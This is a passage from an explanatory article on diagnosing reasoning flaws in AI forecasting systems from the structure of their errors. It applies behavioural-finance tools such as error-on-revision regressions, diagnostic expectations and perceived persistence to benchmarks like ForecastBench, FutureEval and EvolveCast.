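# Diagnosing an AI forecaster's reasoning flaws from the structure of its errors

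## What a pattern of errors can reveal that a score cannot

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or combined with search tools and prompts, that gives probabilities or numerical predictions for future events. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by collecting forecasts, waiting for the outcomes and averaging the errors into a score. Another approach looks for patterns in the errors. A system's probabilities may keep climbing for weeks after a piece of good news, or its long-range numerical forecasts may overshoot and then reverse, and either pattern could reveal the rule behind the forecasts. Most of the methods come from behavioural finance, the study of how investors and analysts depart from rational prediction, and researchers have only recently applied them to language models. A developer who knows which rule is at fault can try to fix it, but a poor score doesn't identify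 the rule.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual AI forecaster as a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start subordinate agents. An error in the final forecast can therefore come from the model, the articles the search step fetched, or the step that merges several answers into one.

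### Forecasts, errors and revisions

A forecast is either a probability for an event, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before a certain date, or a number for a series, such as the average US petrol price in April. In both cases, the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 70% has an error of +0.30 if the event happens and −0.70 if it does not. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the outcome, and a forecast revision is the new forecast minus the earlier forecast of the same outcome.

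Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives forecasts for the Kansas race from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability. On 26 October, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning and the market gave him 38%. On 2 November, the figures were 55% and 53%. He won, so the superforecasters' final error was +0.45 after a revision of +0.03, and the market's was +0.47 after a revision of +0.15. The market may have been slow to absorb earlier news, or the last week's news may have justified the whole jump, but one race is not enough to tell which.

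The standard measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a public test of AI forecasts under that name, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The final forecasts in Kansas scored about 0.20 and 0.22. Squaring discards the sign of the error, so the score can be used to rank forecasters but doesn't show whether their forecasts were too high or too low, which matters for diagnosis.

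Calibration retains some of the information that the Brier score discards. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question. In one recent tournament for AI systems, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". A program that answered 33% to all of them would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.22.

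### The rational benchmark

Good forecasts of uncertain events often miss, so a miss alone doesn't show that a forecast was faulty. Researchers usually compare the forecast with the rational benchmark instead, which is the best forecast possible given the information available at the time. If "best" means having the smallest average squared error, the benchmark is the conditional expectation E[x | I], the average value of the outcome x over all cases with the same information I.

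The benchmark's error is e = x − E[x | I], and its average given the same information is E[x | I] − E[x | I] = 0. This means that I cannot be used to identify a group of cases where the benchmark's average error is expected to be above or below zero. The likelier sign of a single error may still be known in advance. For example, a rational 70% forecast has an error of +0.30 in seven cases out of ten and −0.70 in the other three, which averages zero. But if a forecaster had access to employment reports and its errors after strong ones average +5 points, then adding 5 points after each strong report would have improved the forecasts, so they were not the best possible.

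Predictable errors point to a reasoning flaw only if two conditions hold. First, the forecaster must have had the information that predicts the errors when it made its forecasts. News from the following week will predict anyone's errors, and a system whose search tool missed an article may have reasoned well from the articles it found. Second, the forecaster must be aiming for accuracy. In a contest that rewards only first place, it may sensibly report more extreme numbers than it otherwise would.

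### From a rule to a pattern and back

A heuristic is a simple rule that turns evidence into a forecast and departs from the rational benchmark in a predictable way. Two examples are "move half as far as the evidence warrants" and "expect the latest trend to continue". To diagnose a heuristic, a researcher works out what pattern of errors it would produce and looks for that pattern in the forecasts. Most of the difficulty is in the next step, which is to work out which other rules, or which circumstances that involve no reasoning flaw, would produce the same pattern.

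Two hypothetical forecasters, Timid and Bold, start at 50% on each of a long list of events. Then they get news about each event, which is equally likely to be good or bad. 70% of the events happen after good news and 30% after bad news, so the forecasters should rationally move to 70% or 30%. Timid underreacts, moving only to 60% or 40%, while Bold overreacts, moving to 80% or 20%.

| | Rational | Timid | Bold |
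|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after good news (70% happen) | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Forecast after bad news (30% happen) | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Average error after good news | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average error after bad news | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Average error overall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Over 100 events with good news, Timid collects 70 squared errors of 0.16 and 30 of 0.36, which average 0.22. Bold collects 70 of 0.04 and 30 of 0.64, which also average 0.22. The bad-news half mirrors this, so each forecaster's average error across both halves is zero. A leaderboard would rank them equal no matter how many such events it scored, yet they need opposite corrections. On average, Timid's errors have the same sign as its revisions, while Bold's have the opposite sign. Economists measure this relation between errors and revisions with a regression.

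A calibration chart would also have separated them, since events that Timid puts at 60% happen 70% of the time. But the chart cannot show why Timid makes this error. Imagine a third forecaster, Hedger, who reads the news correctly and then reports a number halfway between its true estimate and 50%. On these events Hedger gives 60% and 40%, exactly like Timid, so the pattern is real evidence of a fault but poor evidence of which fault. Telling them apart requires a case where their rules produce different forecasts. Suppose the events start at a warranted 80%, with good news warranting 90% and bad news 70%. After bad news, both forecasters drop by 5 points, Timid from 80% to 75% and Hedger from 65% to 60%. Since 70% of these events happen, Timid's forecasts are on average 5 points too high and Hedger's are 10 points too low.

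*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) examined why GPT-4.5, a model from that February, still led newer models on ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets. The prompt had included a recent market price, and the model's forecasts were very close to it, as they would be if it were copying the price. The correlation was 0.994, 26 of 122 forecasts matched the price exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The accuracy score did not reveal this pattern, because a price copied from a good market scores well.

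A skilled independent forecaster would also agree with an accurate market much of the time, but would be unlikely to match it to the decimal in a fifth of all cases. Dominus (2026) suggests another explanation in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts on the benchmark. The price in the prompt dates from ten days before the forecast deadline, and a system with web access could look up the live price instead. A forecast that resembles a price could therefore come from copying the prompt or from looking up the live price, so Dominus does not treat the resemblance as evidence of how the system made the forecast.

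To test whether a forecaster follows a suspected rule, researchers can change the one input the rule needs and see whether the forecasts change. This gives much better evidence than a correlation, and it is far easier to do with a language model than with a stock analyst. ForecastBench runs its own models on identical questions with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score that Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The models' median was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The models clearly depended on the price, and their departures from it made them less accurate on balance.

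### A series with known persistence

For forecasts of numbers, the cleanest tests use a process whose rational forecast anyone can calculate. The standard choice is the first-order autoregressive process:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + shock

Here x(t) is the series' current deviation from its long-run average, and the shock is an unpredictable disturbance that averages zero. The persistence, ρ, is the share of the current deviation that carries over, on average, to the next period. At ρ = 0 the series is noise around its average, and the latest value doesn't help predict later ones. At ρ = 1 it is a random walk, and the best forecast of every future value is the latest one. In between, the series drifts back towards its average, faster when ρ is smaller. The rational forecast is ρx(t) one period ahead and ρ^h x(t) h periods ahead.

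Suppose a series has an average of 100 and a persistence of 0.5, and stands at 108. The table follows its deviations from the average through five shocks: +2, −1, +3, −4 and +1. It compares the rational forecaster with one whose forecasts imply a persistence of 0.9 (the forecaster's "perceived persistence").

| Current deviation | Rational forecast of next | Forecast with perceived persistence 0.9 | Next deviation | Rational error | Error of the 0.9 forecaster |
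|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6 | +2 | −1.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 2 | −1 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | +3 | +2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | −2 | −4 | −5.6 |
| −2 | −1 | −1.8 | 0 | +1 | +1.8 |

The rational forecaster's errors are the shocks. The other forecaster's errors equal the shock minus 0.4 times the current deviation from the average, so anyone who can see the current value can partly predict them. On average, this forecaster's forecasts are too high when the series is above its average and too low when it is below. This forecaster is extrapolating, which means projecting recent values further forward than the process warrants. The gap between the two forecasts also widens at first with the horizon. From the opening value of 108, the rational forecast for three periods ahead is 101 and the extrapolator's is about 105.8.

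Five periods are too few to prove anything. In the third row, the extrapolator did better than the rational forecaster by luck, because the shock was large and positive. A researcher can generate thousands of periods of this process by computer with ρ fixed in advance, so the benchmark is not open to dispute. The benchmark is less certain for real series such as inflation or protest counts, because their persistence must be estimated and may change.

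### Where the forecasts come from

Testing how a forecaster revises its predictions requires at least two dated forecasts of the same outcome by that forecaster. Large collections of human forecasts include these, but most of the main tests of AI do not.

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, let its volunteers change a probability as often as they liked until the question closed. Its records therefore contain long series of forecasts for the same event. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets its human members update their forecasts in much the same way. Researchers can use both sets of records to check whether people revised their forecasts far enough.

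The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues a new round of questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and conflict counts. Karger and colleagues ask for one forecast on each market question and eight on each dataset question, at horizons from 7 days to 10 years. The eight forecasts are well suited to studying how errors grow with the horizon, but they don't show how a forecaster revises a forecast, because all eight are made on the same day about different outcomes. Comparing rounds does not easily show revisions either. A typical dataset question asks whether a value will have risen since the date of the round, so the threshold changes each time. The same market question could in principle appear in two rounds, but a researcher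 would have to match the pairs.

In the original design, Karger and colleagues score forecasts on open market questions against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. That is a reasonable stopgap for a leaderboard, but a diagnosis should count only resolved questions, because the "error" on an open question would be disagreement with the crowd.

FutureEval, Metaculus's AI testing programme, includes a leaderboard of models running on a fixed prompt, a tournament every four months for bots built by outside developers, and human baselines from professional forecasters. Some questions ask for a probability and others for a number, for which bots must submit a full distribution. In the spring 2026 tournament, each question was open for 90 minutes, and Metaculus scored the forecast in place when it closed. Almost no news can arrive in that time, so the tournament effectively tests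 a single forecast per question.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticizes ForecastBench for not capturing how forecasters update their forecasts as new information arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the benchmark's design supports it.

Researchers who want to study how AI forecasters revise their forecasts have had to collect those revisions deliberately. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) put questions to models at two dates and compared the changes in their forecasts with those of human forecasters. In one test, the models received either the latest news item or every item between the two dates. Providing every item brought no consistent improvement, and for the larger models in that comparison, such as Qwen-7B and LLaMA-8B, it often made the direction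 of the revision agree less with the humans'. Those models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the human revisions used for comparison can themselves be too slow or too fast. The study's design is more valuable than its results because a researcher can put the same question to a model on any schedule, as often as the budget allows, which no panel of people would tolerate.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

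Until recently, AI forecasters were clearly worse than the best people, so the need for such work was obvious. In FutureEval, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.03 in the second. Their lead then fell to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the bots gave the true outcome 50%, a lead of 20.03 would mean the professionals gave it 61%, and a lead of 0.26 would mean they gave it 50.13%. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still finished above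 every individual bot.

ForecastBench results moved the same way. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the benchmark's top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were too. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

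The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last asked the superforecasters in 2024, so it compares them with today's systems by statistical extrapolation across different questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated minimally, unlike in their normal forecasting. Dominus tested the entries against the market price they had been shown and found that 442 of 527 did significantly worse than that price. None, including the human median, did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Still, two independent programmes now find the best AI systems about level with the best people. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, with conditional and causal questions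 still open.

An AI system can match other forecasters' accuracy and still have flaws in its reasoning. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that the systems sometimes misapply probability, place too much confidence in their reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. These are a practitioner's impressions, with no estimate of how often each fault occurs, and leaderboards are poorly suited to confirming or refuting them.

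An average score can't reliably detect a small difference in skill from a small number of questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 comparison, which had 99 questions and a 95% confidence interval running from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. With the same spread from question to question, it would take about 19,000 questions to establish a lead as small as the summer's 0.26. An average can also hide differences that offset each other. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numeric ones. That split rests on small samples and may be luck, but two teams can nearly tie on average without forecasting alike.

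A test for a particular pattern can also detect a fault with fewer questions than a score needs. Timid's average error in the direction of the news is 0.10, and a single outcome varies around its probability with a standard deviation of about 0.46, so roughly 84 questions are enough, on average, to put that error two standard errors from zero. Detecting the same fault by comparing Timid's Brier score of 0.22 with the rational forecaster's 0.21 takes about 336 questions, four times as many, and requires a rational forecaster to compare with. This advantage holds only if the researcher specified the pattern beforehand. A researcher who searches the same 84 questions for any pattern, by topic, horizon, direction and size of revision, will probably find one whether or not the forecaster has a fault.

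## Drift after news: do revisions predict later errors?

When a company reports better profits than investors expected, its share price jumps and then, on average, keeps rising for weeks. Bernard and Thomas documented this drift in 1989. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside related findings that price moves tend to continue when they come with news and reverse when they come without identifiable news, and that distracted investors react too little. The usual explanation is that investors underreact at first, moving the price only part of the way, so the direction of the first jump helps to predict later moves.

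Prices are ambiguous evidence about beliefs because a price that keeps rising may reflect either underreaction or compensation to investors for a risk. Eugene Fama, a leading defender of efficient markets, argued in 1998 that overreaction and underreaction turn up about equally often and that the findings are sensitive to the choice of method. Recorded forecasts avoid the ambiguity about risk because they state the belief directly. If a forecaster underreacts, its errors should tend to have the same sign as its revisions.

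### The regression of errors on revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a standard test. It needs two forecasts of the same outcome x, one from an earlier date and one from a later date t:

x − F(t) = a + b[F(t) − F(t−1)] + residual

The left side is the forecast error after the revision, and the term in brackets is the revision. The intercept, a, measures any constant bias, such as forecasts that are always five points too high. The error-on-revision coefficient, b, is the average change in the error for each extra point of revision. For a rational forecaster, b is zero because it already knows its own revision.

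Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance, news arrives that warrants 60%, and the model moves to 50%, a revision of +10 points. Over many such questions the event happens 60% of the time, so the error averages +10 points, and b is 10/10 = 1. The table gives other responses to the same news.

| New forecast | Share of the warranted move | Revision | Average error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.25 | +5 | +15 | 3 |
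| 50% | 0.5 | +10 | +10 | 1 |
| 56% | 0.8 | +16 | +4 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | +30 | −10 | −0.33 |
| 80% | 2 | +40 | −20 | −0.5 |

If g is the share of the warranted move that the forecaster makes, then b = (1 − g)/g. This scale is not symmetric around zero. A forecaster that halves every move has a b of 1, while one that doubles every move has a b of −0.5, and b never falls below −1 however much the forecaster exaggerates. A coefficient of −0.4 therefore indicates a worse fault than +0.4. Timid and Bold, the two hypothetical forecasters with equal Brier scores, have coefficients of 1 and −0.33.

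If revisions are ten points up or down, a true b of 1 is two standard errors from zero with about 100 resolved questions. For the model that makes four fifths of the warranted move, with revisions of 16 points, the same separation requires about 600 questions.

### A slow consensus of rational forecasters

Coibion and Gorodnichenko developed the test for the average forecast of a group, where a positive b has a fairly innocent explanation. Suppose every forecaster starts from the same forecast F(t−1), receives a private signal s of the outcome with some noise in it, and puts weight G on the new information:

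new forecast = F(t−1) + G[s − F(t−1)]

Across many forecasters the noise cancels, so the average signal equals x. The consensus then has

revision: F(t) − F(t−1) = G[x − F(t−1)]

error: x − F(t) = (1 − G)[x − F(t−1)]

Dividing the second line by the first gives b = (1 − G)/G, so a consensus with a b of 1 has a G of one half. If x is a future value of a moving series, later shocks add to the error, but they don't change b because nobody could have foreseen them.

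Economists call this account noisy information. In a rival account, called sticky information, forecasters get full information when they update, but only a share G of them update in any period. The consensus therefore moves a share G of the way from the old forecast to the up-to-date one, which gives the same b.

Forecasters reason well in both accounts. Under noisy information, each one discounts a signal because it is unreliable. Under sticky information, those who have looked at the news are right, and the others haven't looked yet. In a column for VoxEU, Coibion and Gorodnichenko note that earlier tests could reject the standard theory of expectations without showing whether irrationality or imperfect information was responsible. They found widespread evidence consistent with imperfect information among professional forecasters and other groups in the US and abroad. Larsen-Hallock, Rej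 and Thesmar (2022) explain in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* that a b of zero requires both rationality and full information for a consensus forecast, but only rationality for an individual's forecast.

A search tool that misses half the articles doesn't by itself give a single AI forecaster a positive b, provided the forecaster correctly weighs the articles it finds and keeps the earlier ones. But many systems start each forecast afresh. If the second search no longer returns an article that informed the first forecast, the system loses valid evidence, and b can turn negative even if the system doesn't give the new articles too much weight.

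### Diagnostic expectations

The best-known rule that produces a negative b is diagnostic expectations. A forecaster who follows it exaggerates whatever the latest news has made more likely. Formally, the forecaster multiplies the correct new probability of each outcome by

(new probability / old probability)^θ

and rescales the results to add up to one. At θ = 0 the forecast is rational, and a higher θ means more exaggeration. In the earlier example, the news raised the event's probability from 40% to 60%, a ratio of 1.5, and lowered the probability of the alternative by a ratio of 0.67. At θ = 0.5 the multipliers are the square roots, 1.22 and 0.82. They turn 60% and 40% into 0.73 and 0.33, which rescale to 69% and 31%. The revision is +29 points, the average error is −9, and b is about −0.32.

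For a numerical forecast, the rule simplifies if the probabilities follow a bell curve whose width the news leaves unchanged. Writing E(t) for the rational forecast at time t, the diagnostic forecast is

F(t) = E(t) + θ[E(t) − E(t−1)]

If the earlier forecast was rational, the revision is (1 + θ)[E(t) − E(t−1)] and the predictable part of the error is −θ[E(t) − E(t−1)]. So b = −θ/(1 + θ), or −0.33 at θ = 0.5. If the earlier forecast exaggerated older news, the revision also includes a correction of that exaggeration, which brings b slightly closer to zero.

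The rule multiplies the change that the news warrants, so a diagnostic forecaster won't change its forecast when the news warrants no change. This limit helps with diagnosis.

### Members who overreact in a group that underreacts

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) ran the regression on individual and consensus forecasts of macroeconomic and financial variables. Individual forecasters typically overreacted to news, while the consensus underreacted. The paper reconciles the two results by combining diagnostic expectations with private, noisy information.

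In a small example, every forecaster starts at 100 and the outcome is 110. The signals are so noisy that a rational forecaster would give them a weight of 0.4, but a θ of 0.5 raises the weight to 0.6. One forecaster receives a signal of 130 and forecasts 118, while another receives a signal of 90 and forecasts 94. The best forecast from a signal of 130 alone is 112, so the first forecaster is on average 6 too high after revising up by 18, which gives a b of −0.33. The consensus rises from 100 to 106 and is still 4 too low, which gives a b of +0.67.

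Each forecaster gives a single noisy signal too much weight. Averaging the signals cancels the noise, so the average should get far more weight than any one signal, but its weight in the consensus is only 0.6. In this model, the consensus underreacts whenever (1 + θ)G is below 1.

*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) argues that such combined models can't reproduce the pattern for consumer prices, where forecasts overreact from the start. According to the paper, extrapolation explains more of the evidence because it produces delayed overreaction when a variable builds up before it fades, and immediate overreaction when the variable peaks at once. The split between individual and consensus coefficients is therefore good evidence that information is dispersed, but weaker evidence for the diagnostic rule.

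AI forecasters often report the average of several runs, and b can likewise differ between the individual runs and that average. If all the runs read the same articles, no run has information that the others lack. Averaging then mainly removes random variation between answers, and that variation alone can make a single run's b negative. But if each run does its own search, the runs resemble forecasters with private signals, and their average can have a positive b even if every run weighs its articles correctly.

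A developer who saw only the average might train the model to react more strongly, which would make every run worse. A better repair would be to leave the runs unchanged and move their average further from the earlier forecast. To tell which repair is right, the developer has to keep the individual runs and the articles each one read, and estimate b for both the runs and the average.

### When one slope hides two reactions

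Larsen-Hallock and colleagues studied how errors relate to revisions in 63,601 analyst forecasts of company sales growth. After revisions of ordinary size, errors had the same sign as the revision, which indicates underreaction. After very large revisions, they had the opposite sign, which indicates overreaction. The researchers suggest that analysts give all sales news the same weight, even though sales are subject to two kinds of shock. Extreme sales figures mostly come from temporary shocks, so they should get much less weight than ordinary ones.

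A straight-line regression on such data can give a b near zero for a forecaster who is wrong about both kinds of news. It can also give a misleadingly negative b, because a 30-point revision influences the slope nine times as much as a 10-point revision. Plotting the average error against the size of the revision would show the problem.

The type of news matters too. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, used the text of 1.1 million analyst reports to predict each revision of an earnings forecast, then regressed the forecast errors on the predicted part of the revision, topic by topic. In short-term forecasts, the analysts underreacted to five of the six topics. In long-term forecasts, they overreacted significantly to news about business operations, management and the wider economy, but hardly at all to news about profitability. Ke tentatively suggests that stories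 stay in memory better than statistics. A researcher can test this more directly on a language model by giving it the same news once as a story and once as a table of figures.

### Bybee's survey of GPT-3.5

Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, made an early attempt to connect this regression with a language model. He sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave their headlines to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one at a time. For each of 14 series, the prompt asked whether the news would increase or decrease it. GPT-3.5 could also answer "uncertain", and did so between 58% of the time (for the S&P 500 share index) and 92% (for housing starts). Bybee summarised the other answers in each period as a balance:

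(increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

He compared the balance with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey by the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. The balance tended to rise when the professionals revised their forecasts upwards, with a pooled correlation of 0.26. He then correlated the balance with the professionals' forecast errors, using the 11 series where it had tracked their revisions. The pooled correlation was 0.14, with a t-statistic of 2.39. Among individual series, the correlation was 0.31 for industrial production and 0.32 for consumer prices, but negative for corporate bond yields and residential investment. The pooled correlation between the professionals' own revisions and their errors was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

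The regression doesn't establish Bybee's conclusion that GPT-3.5's expectations show the underreaction commonly found in the professional consensus, because it uses the professionals' forecast errors, not the model's. A positive coefficient means that when GPT-3.5 rated the headlines as good for industrial production, the professionals' forecasts tended to be too low. A model that interpreted the news perfectly would produce the same result. GPT-3.5 also had no earlier forecast to revise, since it saw each headline alone and gave only a direction, a confidence and a rough magnitude. The regression is better evidence that the professionals as a group underreacted to the news than that GPT-3.5 did.

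GPT-3.5's training data covered most of the period, so some of its forecasts may reflect the actual outcomes. *The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023), a later version of the paper, found similar correlations with the surveys for articles published after the training data ended. That check covers only five quarters of professional forecasts and doesn't repeat the regression on errors.

For the stock market, GPT-3.5's answers looked more like extrapolation. They were more optimistic after a year of high returns, and lower returns tended to follow optimistic answers. Bybee also asked for a short reason with each answer. In an account of the work for Chicago Booth, he says the reasons suggest that the model doesn't understand that good news about profits should raise prices today, not in the future. The correlations alone couldn't give such a specific diagnosis, but a model's stated reasons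 may not be what produced its answer.

### EvolveCast and the size of a revision

The later paper *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* introduced EvolveCast, a benchmark that tests how models revise forecasts after news. It has 1,613 question-news pairs built from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. New comments on a question were taken as a sign that something had happened. Software searched for news from the week before the comment and kept the title and headline of the article most similar to it. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question as of its opening date without news, and again as of the article's publication date with the headline.

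The benchmark compares the change in the model's forecast, Δp, with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast, Δh. It measures how often they match in direction as the share of pairs in which both forecasts rose, both fell or both stayed roughly still. To compare the size of the changes, it mainly uses the average of (Δp − Δh)².

When the models stated their confidence in words and numbers, they agreed with the crowd's direction in 22% to 35% of pairs. The average squared gap was between 0.023 and 0.027, or a typical gap of 15 or 16 points. On average, the models' forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before it.

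These figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that models tend to update conservatively, because the squared gap, like the Brier score, doesn't distinguish moving too far from moving too little. Jhang (2026) also notes in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the study's main text never directly compares the sizes of the models' and humans' moves.

A separate test, in which three of the models chose between "up", "down" and "still", gives more direct support. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters strongly favoured "still", while the smallest often chose "up" when the crowd had gone down or hadn't moved. In the main test, however, the same three models seldom stayed still when the crowd did. The answer format may explain part of the difference. The models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't move by four points, only stay put or jump by about ten.

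### Is the crowd a fair standard?

EvolveCast uses the crowd as its standard because the final outcome seems too crude. If current news makes an event 60% likely, a model that answers 100% shouldn't get credit when the event happens. This objection is fair when one forecast is judged by one outcome, but much weaker for a group of forecasts, such as the error-on-revision regression uses, because the luck of single outcomes averages out. If a model's revisions are around ten points, the 203 outcomes would be enough to detect that it makes only half of each warranted move, but not to detect a milder fault.

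If the crowd reacts slowly to news, comparing models with it makes them seem more reactive than they are. Suppose the news warrants a move from 40% to 60% and the crowd only reaches 50%. A model that makes the full move then appears to overreact by ten points, while one that makes half the move appears correct. Crowds of this kind can be slow because some members don't return to update their forecasts. If this were the only problem with the comparison, a finding that models move less than the crowd would understate how much they underreact.

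But the crowd's revision reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the article's publication, while the model received only one headline. A rational reader of that headline alone should often revise less than the crowd. Giving the models every headline in between, as the study also did, reduces this problem, although headlines still omit most of what a forecaster could read.

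The paper's evidence for the crowd's reliability is weak as well. It reports that roughly half of the observed frequencies on Metaculus fell within a 90% interval around perfect calibration, whereas about 90% should if the crowd were perfectly calibrated. The paper also converts the crowd's probability P into a confidence score, σ((ln P − ln 0.5)/ln 2), but doesn't convert the models' answers. If σ is the usual logistic function, the score changes by less than four points when the crowd moves from 80% to 90%, so a model that copied the crowd exactly would appear to overreact.

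Two studies of prediction markets suggest ways to check the standard. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compares prices during live games with a benchmark probability calculated from the state of the game. An efficient price should move one for one with the benchmark, and any gap between them shouldn't predict later price changes. If the gap does predict them, the price is correcting gradually.

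The other method needs no benchmark. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) measures whether an official forecast moves towards the market price or the price moves towards the forecast. After a typical disagreement of 1.49°F, the forecast moved 0.063°F towards the market. A typical forecast revision of 0.43°F moved the market by only 0.016°F. The official forecast was evidently slower. The same pair of regressions, applied to a model and a crowd over several dates, would show which one tends to follow the other, although the leader could still be wrong.

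### Stronger models in 2026

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested models on 1,367 resolved events from prediction markets and found that they absorbed information more slowly than the markets as events neared resolution. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had models estimate economic indicators shortly before official release. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, relied on stale figures and sometimes got the sign wrong as a result. This looks like underreaction, but the model may only have lacked newer information.

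In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) report something closer to the opposite, though in models as small as EvolveCast's. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 resolved questions, with and without news articles. Only 15% of the events happened. The model's average forecast was 33% without articles and 49% with them, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. The average also rose with the number of articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. This looks more like a habit of treating any coverage as a reason for "yes" than exaggeration of what each article says. If the habit added the same amount to every forecast, it would show up in the intercept, a, of the error-on-revision regression, which is a good reason to report a as well as b.

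Jhang tested 15 model configurations, including the recent gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, on short everyday scenarios. Each model gave the probability of a statement before and after reading one sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening it. On average, all 15 moved their probabilities in the direction the annotators had marked, by 16 to 29 points. When "someone said that" introduced the sentence, the moves shrank by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the configurations. The annotators marked only the direction, not how far the models should have moved, and Jhang makes no claim of overreaction or underreaction.

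Dehkordi and colleagues tested whether "decision models", language models that return probabilities for set questions instead of writing text, could judge the market's reaction to news. They showed the models company news from January to July 2026 and the share price move, then asked whether the market had gone too far or not far enough. When the models called a move an underreaction, the price did not later move further in the same direction. This is poor evidence about how the models revise their own forecasts, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on such a model to diagnose a forecaster that reacts too slowly to news.

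None of these studies estimates b for a current frontier model's forecasts of real events. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) runs the full regression on a model's own forecasts, but for artificial series. Qwen3-32B received 40 past values of a first-order autoregressive process and forecast the next two. One round later, it forecast the second of those two values again. The revision was the change between its two forecasts of that value, and the error was the difference between the newer forecast and the actual value. The coefficient was negative at every level of persistence, from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1.

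Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor changed almost nothing. Warning it about extrapolation brought b to −0.438 and −0.150 at the two extremes. After fine-tuning (further training) on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecast as the answer, b was statistically indistinguishable from zero throughout.

The result at ρ = 0 counts against the diagnostic rule. The rational forecast never changes in that case, so a diagnostic forecaster would have nothing to exaggerate, yet Qwen3-32B revised its forecasts. The coefficient b doesn't measure how serious this fault was. When no revision is warranted, forecasts that vary equally and independently at the two dates give a b of −0.5, whether they vary by one point or by forty. To measure the size of the fault, a researcher has to work out how much persistence the forecasts themselves imply.

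## Seeing trends that are not there: forecasts of series with known persistence

The most direct measure of extrapolation is perceived persistence, the persistence that a forecaster's own predictions imply. It works best when the researcher knows the true persistence and the forecaster sees only the past values. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment with people under these conditions. Their forecasts overreacted to the latest value, more strongly for less persistent series. Other researchers have since given the same task to language models, so the task is one of the few tests with comparable results for people and machines.

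### The experiment

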